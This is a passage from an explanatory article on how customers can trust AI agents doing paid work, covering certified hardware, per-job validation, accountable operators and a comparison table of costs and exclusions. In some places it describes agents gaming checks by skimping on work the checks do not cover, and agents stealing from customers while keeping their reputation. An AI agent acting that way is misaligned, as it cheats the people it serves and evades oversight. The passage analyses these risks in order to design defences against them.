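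These methods can also help catch an operator that switches to a cheaper model after passing an ability test. Sun and colleagues describe systems in which certified hardware links a model's test results to the answers it later gives customers. But an agent's performance also depends on its tools and memory, so certifying the model alone isn't enough.

A certificate of this kind shows that a computation took place, but it may be weak evidence of the work's quality. For example, a perfect proof that a certain model wrote a market analysis doesn't make the analysis correct. Xia and colleagues describe a related limit. Developers can formally verify that a simple rule-based bot meets its specification, but current proof systems can't do this for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

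Because validation applies to each job separately, an agent that builds a good record in order to cheat later gains little from that record. But it does learn what the checks cover, and can save money on the work they don't. Whoever wrote the check effectively decides which work passes, and a mistake in the check affects every job.

### An operator who can be held responsible

All these methods leave out the person or company that usually runs the agent. If customers know who the operator is, the operator has much more to lose when an agent cheats. Suppose the operator of the agent with the $1,000 job runs 50 agents, each with future business worth $200. If customers learn that one of them stole $900 and abandon all 50, the operator loses $10,000 in future business. Customers could also sue the operator.

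*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a service, sold by Kroehl's company MolTrust, that links agents to their operators. Each agent has an identifier and a secret key that proves it controls the identifier. The operator signs a credential stating what the agent may do, and anyone can check the signature. In one example, a shopping agent may place orders but not use the shop's administrative pages. Its credential also sets a maximum purchase, limits the agent to 20 requests an hour, expires after three months, and gives an address where others can check whether the operator has withdrawn it.

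A signature alone does not make an operator accountable, since anybody can create a new key. Some trusted party has to confirm that the key belongs to a real person or company, ideally one with assets or a business to lose. That party can exclude operators, and so can any marketplace that requires its approval. A single organisation runs MolTrust's registry. Kroehl proposes a way for outsiders to check whether a marketplace has followed its published admission rules, but this check would not force the marketplace to admit anyone.

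Governments are also interested in such links. Kroehl notes that Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents calls for each agent to have a verifiable identity and a record of who authorised its actions. In February, the US standards agency NIST launched an agent standards initiative.

A permanent identity helps only if misconduct seriously damages the reputation attached to it. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating is generally more attractive to an agent that keeps part of its reputation afterwards than to one that must start again from nothing. If an agent with a hundred five-star ratings steals $1,000 and receives one star for it, its average is still 4.96. Customers or courts therefore have to treat a serious fraud differently from an ordinary bad review. A cheat might also hide behind a shell company or pay somebody else to register, but doing this repeatedly costs much more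 than opening a new wallet.

### Comparing the options

The methods differ in what they prove and whom they exclude. For example, an agent can't recover the computation it uses for proof of work. An honest agent gets its stake back, but staking excludes agents that don't have the money to put up.

| Evidence | What is spent | Can it be recovered? | What it shows | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
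| Proof of work | Computing time | No | Somebody did the computation | Newcomers with slow hardware |
| Payment history (Anduin) | For a fake record, payments to businesses the buyer uses | No, except by using or reselling the services | Related customers have paid this provider | Providers without customers and buyers without a history |
| Payment limits (AgentValve) | An entry fee and transaction fees | No | Honest agents extend enough trust to cover the payment | Agents with few links to others, and very small payments |
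| Stake | The use of money while it is locked up | The deposit is, unless the agent forfeits it | The agent has something to lose | Operators with little money |
| Vouching | The voucher's money or reputation, put at risk | Yes, if the agent behaves well | Somebody else will take a risk on the agent | Agents without contacts |
| Escrow | The evaluator's fee and a delay in payment | The fee is not | An evaluator approved this job | Providers of very cheap services |
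| Independent validation | The cost of a proof, special hardware or a repeated computation | No | The result passed a particular check | Providers whose work has no clear test |
| Accountable operator | Privacy and the cost of verification | No | Who answers for the agent | Anonymous operators and people without accepted documents |
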